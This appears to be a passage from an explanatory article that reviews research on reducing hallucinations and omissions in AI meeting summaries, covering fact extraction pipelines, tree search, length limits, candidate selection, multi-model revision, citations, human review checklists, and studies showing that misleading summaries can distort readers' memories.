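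Planning can introduce errors too. In one example, the planner requested turns 51 to 74 of a discussion, but those turns did not exist. The critic detected the error and the second attempt succeeded, but according to the study, a critic may also accept a faulty summary.

### Grouping by topic

Splitting by topic would put everything about the flights in one group, including Ruth's later remark, and everything about the lease in another. The model could then process the agreement and the reversal together. This fails if the program that assigns topics puts "hold off until the venue confirms" under the venue. A remark that concerns two topics, such as "We can't afford both the flights and the new floor", may also end up in only one group. If the model has to summarise every group, it must write about marginal topics, on which models make more errors.

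FRAME, a system from Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, extracts individual facts before organising them by theme:

1. A model extracts facts from the transcript, each with the context needed to understand it.
2. It checks the facts against the transcript.
3. It scores their relevance, keeps about 40% and combines duplicates.
4. It arranges the important facts in an outline.
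5. It writes the summary from the outline and the remaining facts, then reviews the draft.

The researchers tested FRAME with GPT-4o on 50 real meetings from the QMSum collection and 50 simulated ones. A language model rated the severity of each kind of error on a scale up to 5. FRAME's median rating for hallucination was 1 on both collections, while GPT-4o with a single prompt had medians of 3 on the real meetings and 4 on the simulated ones. The medians for omission were the same as those for hallucination. These differences are large, but the single-prompt ratings come from an earlier study and may cover different meetings, and the model that rated the errors was also based on GPT-4o.

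Five people also rated summaries of 20 meetings, with each summary tailored to a particular reader. The median severity of factual errors was 2 for an extended version of FRAME, compared with 2.5 and 3.5 for two simpler tailoring methods.

Most of the benefit seems to come from separating the stages. When Kirstein and colleagues had the model extract facts and score their relevance in one step, the hallucination rating rose to 5. Removing the fact check made no measurable difference with GPT-4o. The check had changed only 8 of 150 facts, one of them wrongly.

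FRAME also instructs the model to filter out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". In the invented meeting, this could remove Joan's suggestion of a smaller floor. That would prevent the summary from reporting her suggestion as a decision, but readers wouldn't learn that she had made it.

### Searching for the best combination

Ryu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization*, also split the transcript, but have the model write five candidate summaries of each segment. A program then picks one candidate per segment, joins them and has the model rate the result for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It does this 30 times, using earlier ratings to decide what to try next. At each segment, it picks the candidate with the highest value of

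Q + c√[log(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

Here Q is the average rating of the combinations that used the candidate, n is how many times the program has tried it, and N is how many times the program has reached that point. The constant c, set to 1, controls how strongly the search favours candidates it has rarely tried. Seven segments would allow 78,125 combinations, so 30 trials cover only a tiny fraction. Finally, the model edits the best combination to remove repetition.

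The table gives consistency ratings out of 5, from a language model, for summaries of QMSum meetings.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.22 | 4.31 |
| One pass, then revision | 4.18 | 4.27 |
| Splitting, then revision | 4.33 | 4.66 |
| Splitting with tree search | 4.43 | 4.68 |

With tree search, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the rating of a 72-billion-parameter one writing in a single pass. For Gemma, nearly all the improvement came from splitting. The evaluation may favour tree search, because the search selects for the same four qualities that the evaluation measures.

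With tree search, Qwen's summaries averaged 487 words instead of 163, so they may contain more errors in total even if each statement is more reliable. Ryu and colleagues also report that ordinary summaries were rated less relevant as meetings got longer, while ratings for tree-search summaries held steady. These relevance ratings don't show that tree search prevents factual errors in summaries of long meetings.

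### Writing less

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* tested a 50-word limit on summaries of 100 Arabic articles. Five language models judged the summaries, and the average share they called unfaithful fell from 7.20% to 5.04% with the limit. Six models wrote summaries without the limit, but one of them, Jais-70B, wrote none with it. To make the comparison fair, the percentages shown here leave out Jais-70B and give the share of summaries that each judge flagged.

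| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| ALLaM | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Jais-70B | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| Average | 7.3 | 5.0 |

The whole fall comes from one judge, Llama. The other four flagged 5.75% of summaries on average both with and without the limit. Either Llama detected errors in the longer summaries that the others missed, or it wrongly flagged more of those summaries, and only human labels could settle which. The paper also says that the limit made Jais-70B's own summaries less faithful, but the figures it cites, 15.7% and 18.2%, are the shares of summaries that Jais-70B flagged as a judge.

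A 50-word summary also states fewer facts, so it can contain errors less often even if each statement is no more reliable. Kirstein and colleagues' 250-token summaries contain about 21 facts. At that rate, a 50-word summary would contain five or six and leave out about 15.

The Arabic study didn't compare completeness with and without the limit. For a two-hour meeting, six facts could hardly cover every decision, deadline and person responsible. A better way to shorten the summary is to include only those items and say that it leaves out the rest of the discussion.

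### Choosing among several summaries

Models can write several summaries of the same source, and a checker can pick the best supported. If each summary has a probability q of being free of errors, independently, the chance that at least one of k summaries is free of errors is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each summary has a 40% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is correct is 92%. In practice, the chance is lower because a confusing passage can cause the same error in every summary. The checker also has to identify the correct summary.

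An early version of this approach targeted numbers, dates and other quantities. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) trained a checker on news summaries from XSum and on copies in which they had replaced one quantity with another from the article. A summarisation model produced several candidate summaries of each article, and they used the checker to pick the one whose quantities seemed best supported.

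Three people compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring the checker's choice in 12 and the original in 7. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven over a third of the time. In 21 pairs, at least two people thought both summaries were equally unfaithful, a problem that choosing between them can't fix.

One article reported that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. The checker rated a new summary saying that premiums would rise "by 9.5%" above one that said "by 9%". All three people agreed with this choice, but the new summary was still wrong because it presented the new tax rate as the increase in premiums.

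Newer language models also have trouble picking the right summary. In *MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet discussed sets of summaries, each with one that people had judged faithful. When the other four were unfaithful, they chose correctly 45.5% of the time for interviews and 62.5% for council meetings, compared with 20% for guessing. These percentages could come from just 11 and 16 cases, so they are only rough estimates.

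### Detecting and revising errors

Instead of choosing among drafts, a system can try to repair one. *MAMM-Refine* does this in three steps:

1. Two models discuss each sentence until they agree on whether the source supports it, or reach a limit of ten rounds.
2. For each unsupported sentence, a model explains the error and suggests a correction.
3. A model rewrites the summary using these comments.

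Wan, Chen and colleagues report more faithful summaries of interviews, council meetings and chats, as measured by MiniCheck and GPT-4 ratings. Two different models together detected inconsistencies with a balanced accuracy of 74.3% on interviews and 80.2% on council meetings, compared with 72.7% and 77.7% for Claude alone. In most cases, two copies of the same model did no better than one.

At this level of accuracy, a detector can flag more correct sentences than wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are wrong and the detector has 80% sensitivity and specificity. It flags 8 wrong sentences and 18 correct ones. Deleting the flagged sentences would lower the error rate from 10% to about 3%, but it would also remove a fifth of the correct sentences. Rewriting the flagged sentences could preserve more of the correct ones, if the model leaves correct statements unchanged.

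The reviser also needs enough of the dialogue to judge a flagged statement. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, includes a prompt that gives the model a flagged fact and one turn of the dialogue, with an instruction to revise or discard the fact. If a detector wrongly flagged "Karim will book the flights to Lisbon by Friday", the model might receive only "Yes, by Friday" and discard a correct statement. It would need the earlier turns to verify the statement, and Ruth's later remark to detect that it is out of date.

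Asking for a revision is not a good substitute for finding the errors first. In tests by Ryu and colleagues, an extra revision pass slightly lowered both models' consistency ratings. But checking each claim separately takes more computation. Xie and Ni's system, which left most planted errors in place, can need tens of model calls for a single summary.

### Links to the source

A summariser can link each sentence of its summary to the turns that support it. The sentence about Karim should link to Ruth's request and Karim's reply, so a reader can check the speaker and the deadline in seconds.

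A link doesn't make the sentence correct, though. Ou and Lapata found it hard to get models to cite accurately, and when they checked by hand, merging with citations was hardly more accurate than plain merging. A link to Karim's promise would also look convincing, even though Ruth later put the booking on hold. A reader would have to search the rest of the transcript for "flights" to catch that error.

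Links are more useful for confirming a statement than for finding what is missing. Highlighted passages work similarly, and they didn't help Krishna and colleagues' annotators overall.

### Human review

A careful reviewer can catch errors that automatic checkers miss, but checking takes time. Checking 22 statements would take about 15 minutes at the median speed of Krishna and colleagues' annotators. Reviewers may also disagree. Agreement among Zhou and colleagues' annotators was only 0.63, even with the most similar source sentences highlighted.

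Human-written summaries aren't necessarily more accurate. Zhou and colleagues' detector classed only 80.8% of the facts in human-written meeting summaries as supported, and the summaries covered 15.1% of the key facts. GPT-5's summaries scored far higher on both measures.

A checklist can direct a reviewer to the most serious errors. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives one for language models that judge conversation summaries, but people can use the same questions:

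- Does the summary attribute each statement, proposal and task to the right person?
- Does it reverse a decision or an answer?
- Are the names, numbers, dates and deadlines exact?
- Does it keep negations, conditions and exceptions?

Reviewers should compare the summary with the transcript or recording, not with their memory of the meeting. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found that an inaccurate summary can change what people remember, though their experiment used summaries of a video rather than of a text. Participants watched a short animation of a car hitting a pedestrian and read a summary of it one to two days later. They then answered questions about the video, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

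*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a study of 331 participants in which 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary remembered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary did not protect them. According to *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the researchers had inserted the wrong sign into AI-generated summaries. The study therefore shows that a plausible error can distort memory, but not how often models' own errors do so.

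Scepticism may not be enough to prevent such influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, participants were often influenced by the summaries even when they marked them as unhelpful. The Deccan Herald reports that in another experiment, by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people who received misleading AI summaries or chats remembered less of the true information they had read and were less confident about what they did remember.
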